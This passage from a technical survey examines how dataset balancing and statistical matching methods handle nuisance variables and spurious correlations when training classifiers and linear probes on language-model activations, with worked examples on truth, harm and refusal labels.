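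### Nuisance variables that nobody balanced

In the third digit task, each image also had a green cross on its left or right side, and the position of the cross correlated with the label. The team balanced only color. Accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.647 once the cross no longer predicted the label, so the network had been using the cross. This setup violates a condition of Corollary 4.3, because the cross is part of the input and still helps predict the label when the color is known.

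Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, found a similar problem in photographs of people. They trained networks to name objects in the COCO dataset and actions in the imSitu dataset. They then discarded images until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women. For COCO this left 6,156 of 22,826 training images.

To measure how much gender information remained after balancing, Wang and colleagues trained a second network, an "attacker", to guess a person's gender. From the correct object labels for COCO, the attacker guessed correctly 67.7% of the time before balancing and 53.2% afterwards, where chance is 50%. From the object classifier's outputs, it guessed correctly 70.5% of the time before and 63.2% afterwards. Wang and colleagues also added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as the classifier's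 outputs. The attacker did better with the outputs than with these corrupted labels, by 9.9 percentage points before balancing and 10.4 afterwards. On imSitu, the gap grew from 20.5 to 21.6 points.

They attribute the effect to unlabeled features that still correlate with gender. For example, a dataset may contain equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children may often appear in the cooking scenes and, across the whole dataset, appear more often with women than with men. A network that uses children as evidence of cooking will then predict "cooking" too often for women. Combinations of the annotated objects can't explain much of the effect, because the attacker was given all the object labels at once and still performed close to chance.

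The paper's title is fair, but its measure makes balancing look less useful than it was. The measure compares how well an attacker can infer gender from the classifier's outputs and from corrupted labels. On COCO, balancing made gender harder to infer from both, so the gap stayed level. The attacker also received continuous scores from the classifier but only yes-or-no values for the corrupted labels, and continuous scores can carry more information. Even after balancing, the classifier's outputs on COCO still contained a good deal of gender information, which came from features nobody had listed.

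### Features that mix label and nuisance

Balancing can also fail even when the only nuisance variable is known and perfectly balanced. Suppose the label *y* and the nuisance variable *z* are independent fair coin flips, and the classifier's only input is a feature that equals 1 if *y* or *z* is 1. Three of the four equally likely combinations give a 1, and two of those have *y* = 1, so the best estimate of the probability that *y* = 1 is 2/3 when the feature is 1 and 0 when it is 0. The average prediction is then 2/3 when *z* = 1, because the feature is always 1, and 1/3 when *z* = 0, because the feature is 1 only half the time. The true rate is 1/2 in both cases, so the classifier's predictions depend on *z* even though *z* is independent of the label.

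The fourth digit task used the same rule. The noise had one color if both variables were 0 and the other color otherwise. Worst-group accuracy was 0.000, but the test was harsher than the theory requires. In the test images, color depended on *z* alone, so some high digits appeared in the color that only low digits had in training. This changed *P*(*X* | *Y*, *Z*), which the definition of risk-invariance holds constant. The fair-coin calculation shows that a milder form of the problem occurs without that change.

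Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give an example with continuous features:

*x*₁ = *y* − *z* + noise, *x*₂ = *y* + *z* + noise.

The noise in *x*₁ has a variance of 1.5 and the noise in *x*₂ a variance of 0.5. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ does not contain *z*, so a predictor could ignore the nuisance by weighting both features equally. But the best predictor gives more weight to *x*₂ because it is less noisy. If *y* and *z* are independent with variances 1 and 1.5, this predictor is about 0.30*x*₁ + 0.38*x*₂, which equals 0.68*y* + 0.09*z* plus noise. It therefore depends on the nuisance, although it explains only negligibly more of the variance in *y* than the equally weighted sum does (68% versus 67%).

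The dependence on *z* is small here, but Puli and colleagues show that a predictor trained on balanced data can do worse than one that ignores the input, if the relation between label and nuisance changes enough. The two common kinds of probe also behave differently in this example. In balanced data, the difference in means between high and low values of *y* points along (1, 1), so a probe that uses this direction doesn't depend on *z*. Logistic regression takes the noise into account, so it would tend to depend on *z* again.

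Puli and colleagues also describe how to detect the problem. If the predictor uses mixed features, adding *z* to the input improves the prediction of *y* in the balanced data. A researcher can therefore fit one probe on the activations alone and another on the activations plus the nuisance variable, and compare their losses on held-out balanced data. Their remedy is to look for a representation *r*(*X*) to which *z* adds nothing for predicting *y*, so that *Y* ⊥ *Z* | *r*(*X*) in the balanced data. They prove that a predictor based on such a representation never does worse than one that ignores the input, whatever the relation between label and nuisance. In the example, *x*₁ + *x*₂ is such a representation.

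A penalty during training can help distinguish mixed features from an unlisted nuisance. Schrouff and colleagues penalized differences in the distribution of scores between examples with the same label but different nuisance values. Added to balancing, a moderate penalty clearly raised worst-group accuracy with the mixed feature but lowered it to chance with the green cross, the unlisted nuisance, probably because the network then relied on the cross alone.

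They used this contrast on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to detect blond hair and the nuisance was gender. About half of the women but only 7% of the men were blond. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.314 to 0.674, still well below the overall accuracy of 0.839. Pretraining the network on another image collection brought worst-group accuracy to 0.726. With the penalty on the original data, it was only 0.146, which suggested that there was a nuisance they had not listed. But the standard deviation across training runs was 0.172, so this diagnosis is tentative.

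### When the text determines the label

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing is not always equivalent to deleting the arrows that connect *Y* and *Z* and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. The equivalence fails when the label is a collider, meaning a variable that two others influence, because selecting examples by a collider's value can make its causes correlated even if they were independent before.

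Suppose annotators rate 400 forum posts for harm. Let *x* be 1 if a post contains a threat and *z* be 1 if it is about weapons. *x* and *z* are independent, and each is 1 with probability 0.5. Both make annotators more likely to label the post harmful (*y* = 1), which they do with probability 0.1 + 0.4*x* + 0.4*z*. A researcher treats topic as a nuisance variable and balances *y* against *z*.

| Posts | Harmful: count × weight | Harmless: count × weight | Weighted total |
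|---|---|---|---|
| Other topic, no threat | 10 × 1.67 | 90 × 0.71 | 81 |
| Other topic, threat | 50 × 1.67 | 50 × 0.71 | 119 |
| Weapons, no threat | 50 × 0.71 | 50 × 1.67 | 119 |
| Weapons, threat | 90 × 0.71 | 10 × 1.67 | 81 |

Harmful posts about other topics are uncommon, so they get extra weight, and most of them contain a threat. After balancing, *P*(*x* = 1) is 119/200 = 0.595 when *z* = 0 and 81/200 = 0.405 when *z* = 1. In general,

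*Q*(*x* | *z*) = Σ_y *P*(*x* | *z*, *y*) *P*(*y*),

which depends on *z* unless *x* and *z* are independent within each label. Topic and label are now independent, as the researcher wanted, but topic and threats no longer are.

The new correlation affects the two kinds of probe differently. If the activations encode *x* and *z* along separate directions, the difference-in-means probe gives *z* no weight after balancing. Logistic regression gives *x* a weight of 2.2 before and after balancing, while the weight on *z* falls from 2.2 to 0.5. It stays above zero because, among posts with the same value of *x*, those about weapons are still more likely to be harmful. Among posts with threats, for example, 79% of those about weapons are harmful, compared with 70% of the rest.

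If a researcher balances the data and then penalizes dependence between the probe's scores and the nuisance, the probe can lose information about threats. Veitch and colleagues derived which penalty suits each causal graph. If the label influences the text, the scores should be independent of the nuisance among examples with the same label. If the text influences the label and a hidden common cause links the label and the nuisance, the scores should be independent of the nuisance overall. The penalty for overall dependence is harmless in the original data, where *L* and *Z* are independent. Balancing makes them correlated, so the penalty then discourages the classifier from using *L*. In the forum example, it would penalize a probe that detects only threats.

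Schrouff and colleagues observed this on the product reviews. When they trained on the original data with a medium or strong penalty, accuracy hardly changed as they varied the link between label and word endings. After balancing, a medium penalty made accuracy depend more on that link. At similar penalty strengths, the models trained on balanced data were also less accurate overall. This is the better evidence that balancing can waste information in a causal task. Balancing is a form of selection on *Y* and *Z*. For causal tasks, the results of Veitch and colleagues assume either no selection or no hidden common cause, so a balanced dataset that still has a hidden common cause meets neither assumption.

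### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have known about this effect for decades from case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease (cases) with people who do not (controls). Researchers often match the controls to the cases on variables such as age. Pearce (2016), in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*, gives an example about poverty and death. If researchers compare each person who died with a living sibling, the two will tend to be similarly poor or rich, because poverty runs in families. The study will then find little association between poverty and death, even if poverty raises the risk of death.

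Pearce also describes a hypothetical population in which an exposure doubles the odds of a disease within each age group. Old people are less often exposed and more often ill, so ignoring age gives an odds ratio of 0.86, as if the exposure were protective. Matching 390 controls to the 390 cases by age changes the odds ratio to 1.68, which is still below the correct value of 2.00. Only adjusting for age in the analysis gives 2.00, with or without matching.

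Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland (2018), in *Case–control matching*, attribute the remaining error to a mixture of the original confounding and a new selection bias. The disease and the matching variable both influence who enters the study, so the study conditions on a collider. If the exposure has no effect on the disease, matching does not bias the result. Likewise, in the forum example, balancing would not link threats to the topic if threats had no effect on the label. The side effect therefore occurs only with features that influence the label, which are the features a probe should find.

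The usual remedy is to include the matched variable in the analysis. In the forum example, a logistic regression with *x* and *z* as inputs gives *x* the same weight before and after balancing. Training a probe with a separate intercept for each stratum could make a similar adjustment.

Matching works better in cohort studies than in case-control studies. In a cohort study, researchers choose people by exposure and then record the outcome. *Causal Diagrams* explains that matching in this design can prevent confounding by the matched variables. A probing dataset resembles a cohort study if the label comes first and influences the text (an anti-causal task), because the label then corresponds to the exposure. If annotators label finished texts (a causal task), the label corresponds to the outcome and the dataset resembles a case-control study.

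Epidemiologists also warn against overmatching, which means matching on variables that should be left unmatched. One form wastes data. If nearly everyone in a stratum has the same exposure, as siblings often have similar diets, the stratum provides little information about the effect of exposure. A more serious form is matching on something that the exposure influences. Mansournia and colleagues describe studies of deaths before birth that use the next surviving baby at the same hospital as a control. If the exposure affects the choice of hospital, and the hospital affects survival, matching on hospital removes part of the effect under study.

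It is a mistake to balance a probing dataset on a consequence of the label. Suppose people who lie write longer answers because they invent supporting details. Matching lies and honest answers on length then over-represents short lies and long honest answers, and may remove much of what distinguishes lying. In epidemiology, this kind of bias is often impossible to correct because the fraction of each group that entered the study is unknown. A researcher who balances an existing dataset knows what fraction of each group was kept, and can undo the matching by reweighting the remaining examples, as long as the matching did not remove every example of some combination of label and length.

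Mansournia and colleagues recommend matching on only a few strong, well-measured confounders. This advice suits probes for labels that annotators assign to finished text, but it only partly applies to other probes. Epidemiologists can adjust for a variable in the analysis, whereas a probe has to predict the label of new text from the activations alone.

### Which graph fits a probing label

The theory can be applied to probes by asking how each label came about. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments above trained whole networks on images and reviews, not linear probes on frozen activations.

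**The label comes before the text.** A researcher may instruct a model to lie or be honest, or ask writers for a false statement. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) treats biographies this way, with a person's occupation and gender both existing before the text and influencing its content. This causal order is the most favorable for balancing, even if the label influences the nuisance variable directly, as when writers use "not" to make statements false. Corollary 4.3 can still hold, because it requires only that the nuisance variable carry no information about *L* among texts with the same label. The main dangers are unlisted nuisance variables, features that mix label and nuisance, and balancing on a consequence of the label.

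**The label is read off the text.** Truth judged against a reference and harm rated by annotators belong here. For the truth of clear statements, the collider problem should be mild. If *L* settles the label completely, a predictor based on *L* makes no errors in any distribution, so with enough data balancing can't make the best predictor worse. It can still create new correlations. Suppose 80% of the underlying claims in a dataset are true, and that 70% of the statements affirm their claim while the rest negate it, regardless of whether it is true. Then 62% of the statements are true. Weighting by the formula for *Q* makes 62% of the statements true in each polarity, which means that the underlying claim is true in 62% of the affirmative statements but only 38% of the negated ones. Making half the statements true in each polarity avoids this. (Whether negation should count as a nuisance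 at all is a separate question.)

Ratings of harm are more like the forum example, because annotators disagree and may react to the topic itself. A hidden variable, such as which group of annotators handled which source, can also change the labels. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) builds this kind of confound into text datasets by changing some labels to match a hidden variable and inserting a token that depends on the same variable. Balancing against the token would make it independent of the recorded labels but would not correct the errors in them.

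**The label comes from the model's behavior**, such as whether it refused a request or answered a question correctly. The causal graph depends on where the probe reads the activations. Activations at the end of the prompt come before the answer and help to cause it, so the task is causal. Activations over the answer may instead reflect a decision the model had already made, in which case the task is closer to anti-causal.

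Balancing can do harm in the causal version even without a hidden common cause. Suppose half of the prompts are about chemistry and half about cooking, and the activations contain a danger signal for 80% of the chemistry prompts and 20% of the cooking prompts. The model refuses 90% of prompts with the signal and 10% of those without it, whatever the topic. Topic and refusal are correlated, since the model refuses 74% of chemistry prompts and 26% of cooking prompts. But once we know whether the signal is present, the topic gives no more information about refusal, so the best predictor doesn't use the topic.

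After a researcher balances refusal against topic, the weighted refusal rate among prompts with the signal is 76% for chemistry and 96% for cooking. Without the signal, the rates are 4% and 24%. Topic now helps predict refusal even when the signal is known, so a logistic probe that can read the topic will learn to give chemistry prompts lower scores. One of the graphs in Schrouff and colleagues' proof has this form, with the nuisance influencing the input and the input influencing the label. If topic affects refusal only through a signal that the probe can read, the unbalanced data are better for training.

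## Which correlations in language should be removed

Before balancing a dataset, a researcher has to decide which variables a classifier should ignore. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argued that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between the label and a simple feature, such as the presence of one word, is spurious. "Amazing" mostly appears in positive film reviews, but a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

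They call a task a competency problem if

*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 1/|*Y*|

for every label *y* and simple feature *x*ᵢ, where |*Y*| is the number of labels. With two labels, half of the reviews containing "amazing" would have to be negative. For a dataset with equal classes, this amounts to marginal balance for every word in the vocabulary.

### Finding words that predict the label

Gardner and colleagues model biased data collection as selective rejection. When a writer comes up with an example that pairs a certain word with label 0, they discard it with probability *r* and start again. Label 1 then makes up 1/(2 − *r*) of the examples with that word, or 56% if *r* is 0.2. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged but makes the bias easier to detect.

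Their test compares the observed share *p̂* of a label among a word's *n* occurrences with the share *p*₀ expected without bias:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

In SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labeled entailment, neutral or contradiction, many ordinary words are correlated with a label, even after correcting for testing 28,000 words. With that correction, a word that occurs 100 times counts as correlated if about 57% of its occurrences share a label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. A model trained on SNLI had learned these associations. When its only input was a single word, it gave the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 most biased words than for the 50 least biased. Such inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

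The test is much less useful for a small probing dataset. Suppose 800 statements contain 1,000 different words, and one of the words occurs in 20 statements. With the same kind of correction, all 20 would need the same label for the test to flag the word. A lenient threshold can flag many words by chance. *ToMATO* (2025) reports that between 1.2% and 6.0% of the words in four benchmarks exceed a *z* of 1.96 in either direction, but chance alone could account for up to about 5%. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) instead trains a logistic regression on all single words and two-word phrases, which can combine individually weak cues.

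Gardner and colleagues also studied whether editing texts removes these correlations. Let *s* be the probability that an edit changes the label, and *e* the probability that it changes whether a given word is present, both among edited texts that contain the word. Their result simplifies to

*p*ₑ − ½ = (1 − *e*)(1 − 2*s*)(*p*_b − ½),

where *p*_b and *p*ₑ are the shares of label 1 among texts with the word before and after editing. The correlation disappears if edits change the label half the time. If they always change it, words that the editors leave in place acquire the opposite correlation. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the median *s* was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions was significantly biased. Edits to film reviews always changed the label, and the edited reviews looked as biased as the originals.

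This analysis treats the edited texts as a separate dataset. If a researcher keeps each original alongside its edited version, the opposite correlations cancel for words the edit left in place, but not for words it changed. The formula also assumes that changes to words and labels are independent. This assumption fails when writers make true statements false by inserting "not", as in the running example.

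### Too little and too much balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) reply in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words is not enough. In their example training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, so each word occurs once with each label. A classifier can still memorize the four phrases, and one that has learned "very good" as a positive cue will misclassify "not very good". It also has no basis for classifying "good" on its own.

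Balancing the pairs as well can leave nothing to learn. They illustrate this with exclusive or, where 00 and 11 have label 0, and 01 and 10 have label 1. The two digits together determine the label, though neither predicts it alone. To balance the pairs, they add a copy of each input with the opposite label. Every input then has both labels, so no classifier can do better than chance. The same happens with text if a researcher balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest document, because those combinations include the documents themselves.

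Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a useful middle ground. There is one in their own phrase example if we add "good" and "not very bad" as positive phrases, and "bad" and "not very good" as negative ones. The table gives the number of positive phrases first, then the number of negative ones.

| Words in the phrase | Original four phrases | All eight phrases |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
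| very | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| not | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| very, good | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| not, good | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |

"Very good" no longer predicts the label, but "not" and "good" together still do. Choosing these additions requires knowing that "not" reverses an adjective and "very" does not. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend richer contexts, including negation, instead of balancing, but adding such contexts can itself balance the misleading pairs.

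Statements for a truth probe have the same structure as the exclusive-or example. "Paris is not in Spain" is true because it denies a false claim. In a crossed dataset, neither the correctness of the underlying claim nor polarity predicts truth alone, but together they determine it. A researcher therefore should not balance truth against that combination, but should balance it against the combination of topic and polarity, which was the confound in the 400-statement example.

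### Negation as a nuisance variable

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a small grammar for restaurant reviews to show that a word can predict a label without affecting it, and that the reverse is also possible. If 80% of sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative, the food predicts the sentiment. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" doesn't change the sentiment, so the label is invariant to the food and the correlation is worth removing.

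Suppose that 90% of both the positive and the negative sentences use "is" and the rest use "isn't". Negation then doesn't predict sentiment, but 90% of the sentences with a favorable adjective, such as "delicious", are positive. For adjectives to be uninformative too, half the sentences in each class must contain a negation. Even then, changing either the adjective or the negation can reverse the sentiment. Neither informativeness nor invariance justifies treating "isn't" as a nuisance and "delicious" as a legitimate cue, so Eisenstein concludes that the choice requires knowledge of the task.

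In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), Joshi, Pan and He use two probabilities to distinguish features by their effect on the label. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing or replacing a feature changes an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label changes that label to the first example's. Both probabilities are low for a director's name in a film review. The paper classifies negation in natural language inference as necessary but not sufficient, because removing "not" from a contradiction can change its label, but many sentences with "not" aren't contradictions.

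These definitions don't work well for the truth of simple statements. Adding "not" to an affirmative statement reverses its truth value, so under these definitions "not" is fully sufficient for both labels, even though its presence predicts neither in a crossed dataset. A truth probe's score should instead not depend on polarity among statements with the same truth value. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Spain" should get similar scores, but inserting "not" into the first should change its score. In this sense polarity is a nuisance variable, even though negation affects truth.

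Joshi and colleagues tested whether balancing makes a model invariant to irrelevant and necessary features. Their irrelevant feature was "!!" added to some sentence pairs, and their necessary feature was the word overlap between the two sentences. For each feature, they grouped the pairs by its value, balanced the labels within each group, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. Performance hardly varied with punctuation but varied greatly with overlap, which they take as evidence that balancing does not make a model invariant to necessary features. However, each model saw only one value of the feature in training, like a probe trained only on affirmative statements. The experiment therefore tests transfer to an unseen group, not training on a balanced mixture of both.

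They also removed each feature from the representations of models trained on balanced data. Removing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest group, while removing punctuation did not. This is a reason to be careful about erasing polarity from activations before training a truth probe, because doing so may also remove information about how negation combines with the claim.

### Default associations in a frozen model

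Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that many correlations are useful knowledge. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume so. Training on data in which gifts please and disappoint people equally often could prevent a model from learning this default. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes and concede that a dataset can balance a general association while preserving it in more specific contexts.

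The objection is weaker for a probe on a frozen model, because the model keeps its associations whatever the probing dataset contains. A truth probe relies on those associations, since it can't learn geography from a few hundred labeled statements. Balancing truth against polarity only stops the probe from learning a rule such as "negated statements are usually false", which reflects the habits of the dataset's writers.

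Defaults can also mislead researchers about what a model represents. In a synthetic experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained probes for a concept on representations that did not contain it. Accuracy was about 50% when the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, but rose as the correlation increased, because the probe used the main-task feature instead. Similarly, on real text, probes for language learners' proficiency failed on new collections, and *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) attributes this partly to the probes' reliance on language and topic.

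Freezing the model does not determine which combinations to balance, but it does affect where the competency condition should apply. The condition makes sense for the words of a statement, but applying it to every direction in the activations would make a linear probe useless, because the probe needs a direction along which the classes differ. The model may already have combined "not" with the rest of the sentence, so a single direction can carry information that no single word does.

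Regression is an alternative to balancing if the question is only whether activations carry information beyond a correlated feature. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from several features at once. If leaving out word identity increases the error but leaving out grammatical categories doesn't, the categories add nothing beyond the words. An encoding probe can correct a misleading result from an ordinary probe, but it doesn't produce a classifier for new text.

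Some features should have only a limited influence on a classifier's predictions. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of "8/10" in a film review, which helps when the text is ambiguous but can mislead when the text is clearly negative. They estimate how much the feature changes the label when the rest of the text stays the same, and train the classifier to match that effect. On toxicity and film-review data, this improved accuracy over ordinary training, both overall and on examples that break the correlation. Setting the target effect to zero gives the usual goal of removing the feature's influence. A harm probe should keep any effect the topic has on annotators' ratings if its purpose is to reproduce those ratings, but not if its purpose is to detect threats.

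### Later evidence

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested how much bias balancing single words can remove. (Dodge and Smith also co-wrote *Competency Problems*.) They reweighted the training examples so that thousands of words would predict the labels as little as possible. The table gives the average gap between the label shares for a word or phrase and the shares expected without bias.

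| Dataset | Words, before / after | Two-word phrases, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (entailment) | 0.057 / 0.040 | 0.059 / 0.122 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 0.042 / 0.012 | 0.134 / 0.173 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.154 / 0.047 | 0.215 / 0.224 |

Balancing words made phrases less balanced in all three datasets. On a fourth, which already had little word bias, the method made even the words less balanced. Models trained on the reweighted SNLI and QQP data were still significantly more accurate when words appeared with their usual labels. Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the training data may not be enough. Their results support this only in part, since the reweighting removed less than a third of the word imbalance in SNLI, and examples with unusual labels may be harder or of lower quality. The phrase results are more directly relevant to probing because they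 show that balancing some variables can unbalance others. After reweighting for a few listed variables, a researcher should check whether others have become more predictive.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, argue that balancing can hide subtle biases from researchers. They propose training on examples that follow a bias and testing on those that break it. Accuracy fell by an average of 10 to 32 percentage points compared with training on the full data, across three ways of choosing the examples. They intend this as a test of learning methods, not as a way to collect training data. The approach would suit a comparison of probe-fitting methods, but a probe meant for use should still be trained on the counterexamples too.

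A correlation in the data may also have no effect on a classifier. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns, kept those that predicted a label in two separate samples, and edited texts to remove each pattern without changing the correct label. They concluded that a classifier used a pattern if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label. Of ten patterns in an entailment dataset, one classifier used nine and another used six. On sentiment data, they found no pattern that the classifier used, and training on data balanced for the patterns did not help. Such edits can show which correlations are worth balancing in a probe's training data.

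### What conceptual arguments can settle

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% used a causal definition of "spurious". In 44% of the papers, a correlation counted as spurious because it fails on new data, in 36% because it is irrelevant, in 28% because it is harmful and in 18% because people would not use it. Some papers gave several reasons. These criteria can conflict. The association between mentions of minority groups and toxic comments may hold on new data, but a filter that uses it will penalize harmless mentions of those groups.

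A theorem about balance can't determine which of these criteria to use. One toy example is enough to refute a general claim, such as that balancing every word removes all shortcuts. Experiments are needed to find out how often natural datasets resemble the example and how much accuracy a probe loses as a result. Before running them, the researcher has to state what the probe is for.

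## Matching methods from statistics applied to text

After choosing the variables a probe should ignore, a researcher needs to build a dataset in which those variables don't predict the label. Statisticians have faced a similar task since the 1940s in observational studies, which compare treated and untreated people without assigning the treatment at random. The two groups often differ in other variables, called covariates, such as age. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, uses "matching" for any method that aims to give the groups similar covariate distributions by selecting or weighting their members.

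In a probing dataset, the label takes the place of the treatment, the activations take the place of the outcome, and topic, polarity, length and source are the covariates. The estimated treatment effect then corresponds to the difference in mean activation between matched true and false statements, which is the direction of a difference-in-means probe. Stuart advises researchers to choose matches without looking at outcomes, so that they can't select a sample that gives the result they want. Researchers should likewise settle the probing dataset before computing any probe scores.

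### Exact and coarsened exact matching

Exact matching pairs true statements with false ones that have the same nuisance values, and drops any statements left unpaired. In the unbalanced version of the running example, the rarer label has 40 statements in each combination of topic and polarity. Exact matching on those two variables therefore gives 160 pairs and discards 480 of the 800 statements. Matching on more variables leaves fewer pairs. Stuart cites a 1947 study in which 671 treated and 523 untreated people yielded 23 pairs that agreed on six categorical variables.

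Coarsened exact matching first groups values into bins, such as 10 to 14 tokens, and then matches exactly on the bins. It drops any stratum that contains only one label. In the others, it can keep every statement and use weights. Each true statement gets a weight of 1, and each false statement in stratum *s* gets

(*n*_F / *n*_T) · (*n*_T,s / *n*_F,s),

where *n*_T and *n*_F are the total numbers of true and false statements and *n*_T,s and *n*_F,s are the numbers in the stratum. In the running example, false affirmative statements get a weight of 4 and false negated ones a weight of 0.25.

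These weights give the false statements the same mix as the true ones, so 80% of each class is affirmative. The classes are then jointly balanced, but by the earlier formula the difference in means is still 2t + 1.2i, which includes the interaction between truth and polarity. Weighting both classes to match the whole dataset, which is half affirmative, removes the interaction, so it is the better choice for a probe here. The earlier formula for the jointly balanced distribution *Q* gives the weights for this. In epidemiology, the choice between the two schemes depends on whether the researcher wants the effect on treated people or on everyone.

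### How many length bins to use

Subclassification divides the examples into strata, compares the two groups within each stratum and averages the results. Cochran analyzed the method in 1968 using the link between smoking and lung cancer, with age as the covariate. According to Stuart, Cochran showed that five strata remove at least 90% of the bias due to a single continuous covariate.

A calculation for length gives about the same figure. If lengths follow the same bell curve in both classes, apart from a small shift, the share of the difference in mean length that remains after binning is the average variance within the bins divided by the total variance. The table gives the results for bins with equal numbers of statements. The last column assumes 800 statements spread evenly over two topics, two polarities, two sources and both labels.

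| Length bins | Difference in mean length removed | Statements per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 25 |
| 3 | 79% | 17 |
| 5 | 90% | 10 |
| 10 | 96% | 5 |

Going from five bins to ten removes only six more percentage points of the bias and halves the size of each cell, so five is a reasonable start for a dataset of this size. Stuart says 5 to 10 bins is conventional and suggests that 10 to 20 may suit larger samples.

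Matching true and false statements within length bins leaves a difference in average length that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. If false statements are 3 tokens longer on average, using five bins reduces the difference to about 0.3 tokens. A few texts tend to be much longer than the rest, so the top bin can cover a wide range of lengths and leave a larger difference than this estimate. Pairing the true and false statements closest in length within each bin removes much of the remaining difference.

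### Propensity scores

The propensity score compresses all the covariates into one number. Rosenbaum and Rubin, who introduced it in 1983, defined it as the probability of treatment given the covariates. For a truth probe it is

*e*(*x*) = *P*(true | *x*),

where *x* is a statement's combination of nuisance values. Among statements with a score of 0.8, 80% are true whichever combination they have, so the combination gives no further help in predicting the label. True and false statements with the same score therefore have the same distribution of topic, polarity, length and source.

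Researchers have to estimate the score, usually by logistic regression, and a model without interaction terms can miss a confound. In the earlier dataset of 400 statements, where only the combination of topic and polarity predicted truth, a logistic regression on the two variables gives every statement a score of 0.5. Matching on this score would allow any pairing and leave the confound in place. If the model also includes the product of topic and polarity, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and matching on them removes the confound. Stuart recommends checking the squares and products of the covariates after matching and adding any that remain unbalanced to the model.

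Nearest-neighbor matching pairs each true statement with the false one whose propensity score is closest. A *caliper* is the largest difference in scores the researcher will accept within a pair. Rosenbaum and Rubin suggested a caliper of 0.25 standard deviations of the score's log-odds, and many studies use 0.2 standard deviations.

Without a caliper, matching can leave a dataset unchanged. If a researcher pairs each of the 400 true statements in the running example with a different false one, all 400 false statements are used and the "matched" dataset is identical to the original. Using false statements more than once also solves this problem, but then 40 false affirmative statements about geography have to serve as matches for 160 true ones.

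*Greedy* matching takes the true statements one at a time and pairs each with the closest unused false statement. *Optimal* matching minimizes the total distance over all pairs. Suppose two true statements have 10 and 13 tokens, and two false ones have 5 and 12. If greedy matching starts with the 10-token statement, it pairs 10 with 12 and 13 with 5, for a total distance of 10 tokens. Optimal matching pairs 10 with 5 and 13 with 12, for a total of 6.

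Greedy and optimal matching keep the same four statements, so the choice makes no difference to a probe trained on all of them together. In a study that Stuart cites, optimal matching likewise produced closer pairs but no better balance between the groups. Optimal matching is still useful with a caliper, because greedy matching could lose the pair of statements with 13 and 5 tokens.

*Full matching* keeps more of the data by forming sets of any size that contain at least one example of each label. In a study of coaching for the SAT, a US college admissions test, it reduced the difference in propensity scores from 1.1 standard deviations to between 0.01 and 0.02. The proportions of the two labels differ between sets, so the researcher needs to use weights in the analysis.

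### Raking and entropy balancing

Raking adjusts weights one variable at a time until chosen totals agree. Within each class, it rescales the weights until topic has the desired split, then does the same for polarity. Adjusting polarity may disturb the topic split, so raking repeats the two steps until both splits are right. It needs only the totals for each variable, so it still works when some strata are empty or very small.

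However, raking can leave interactions unchanged. In the 400-statement dataset, each class is already half history and half affirmative, so every weight stays at 1. Raking multiplies whole rows and columns of the table by constants, which doesn't change the odds ratio between topic and polarity within a class. In this dataset, the ratio is (80 × 80)/(20 × 20) = 16 for the true statements and 1/16 for the false ones. Raking gives joint balance for two binary variables only if the ratio is the same in both classes.

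Entropy balancing chooses the weights that are as close to equal as possible while making certain averages, or *moments*, agree between the classes. The researcher might ask for equal average length, equal average squared length and equal shares of each topic. The resulting weights have the form

*w* ∝ exp(λ₁*f*₁(*x*) + λ₂*f*₂(*x*) + …),

where the *f* are the functions that the researcher listed and the λ are constants fitted to meet the conditions. The method guarantees balance only for those functions. Adding the product of topic and polarity to the list fixes the 400-statement dataset. But if the researcher lists every product of the nuisance variables, entropy balancing needs examples in nearly as many strata as exact matching does.

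### Measuring balance

The most common check is the standardized mean difference,

*d* = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / σ,

where x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the average values of a covariate in the two groups. Stuart takes σ from the treated group before matching and keeps it fixed, so that a change in spread doesn't look like a change in balance. Polarity in the unbalanced running example has a *d* of (0.8 − 0.2)/0.4 = 1.5. A common guideline asks for absolute values below 0.25 and a ratio of variances between 0.5 and 2. Many researchers use a stricter limit of 0.1.

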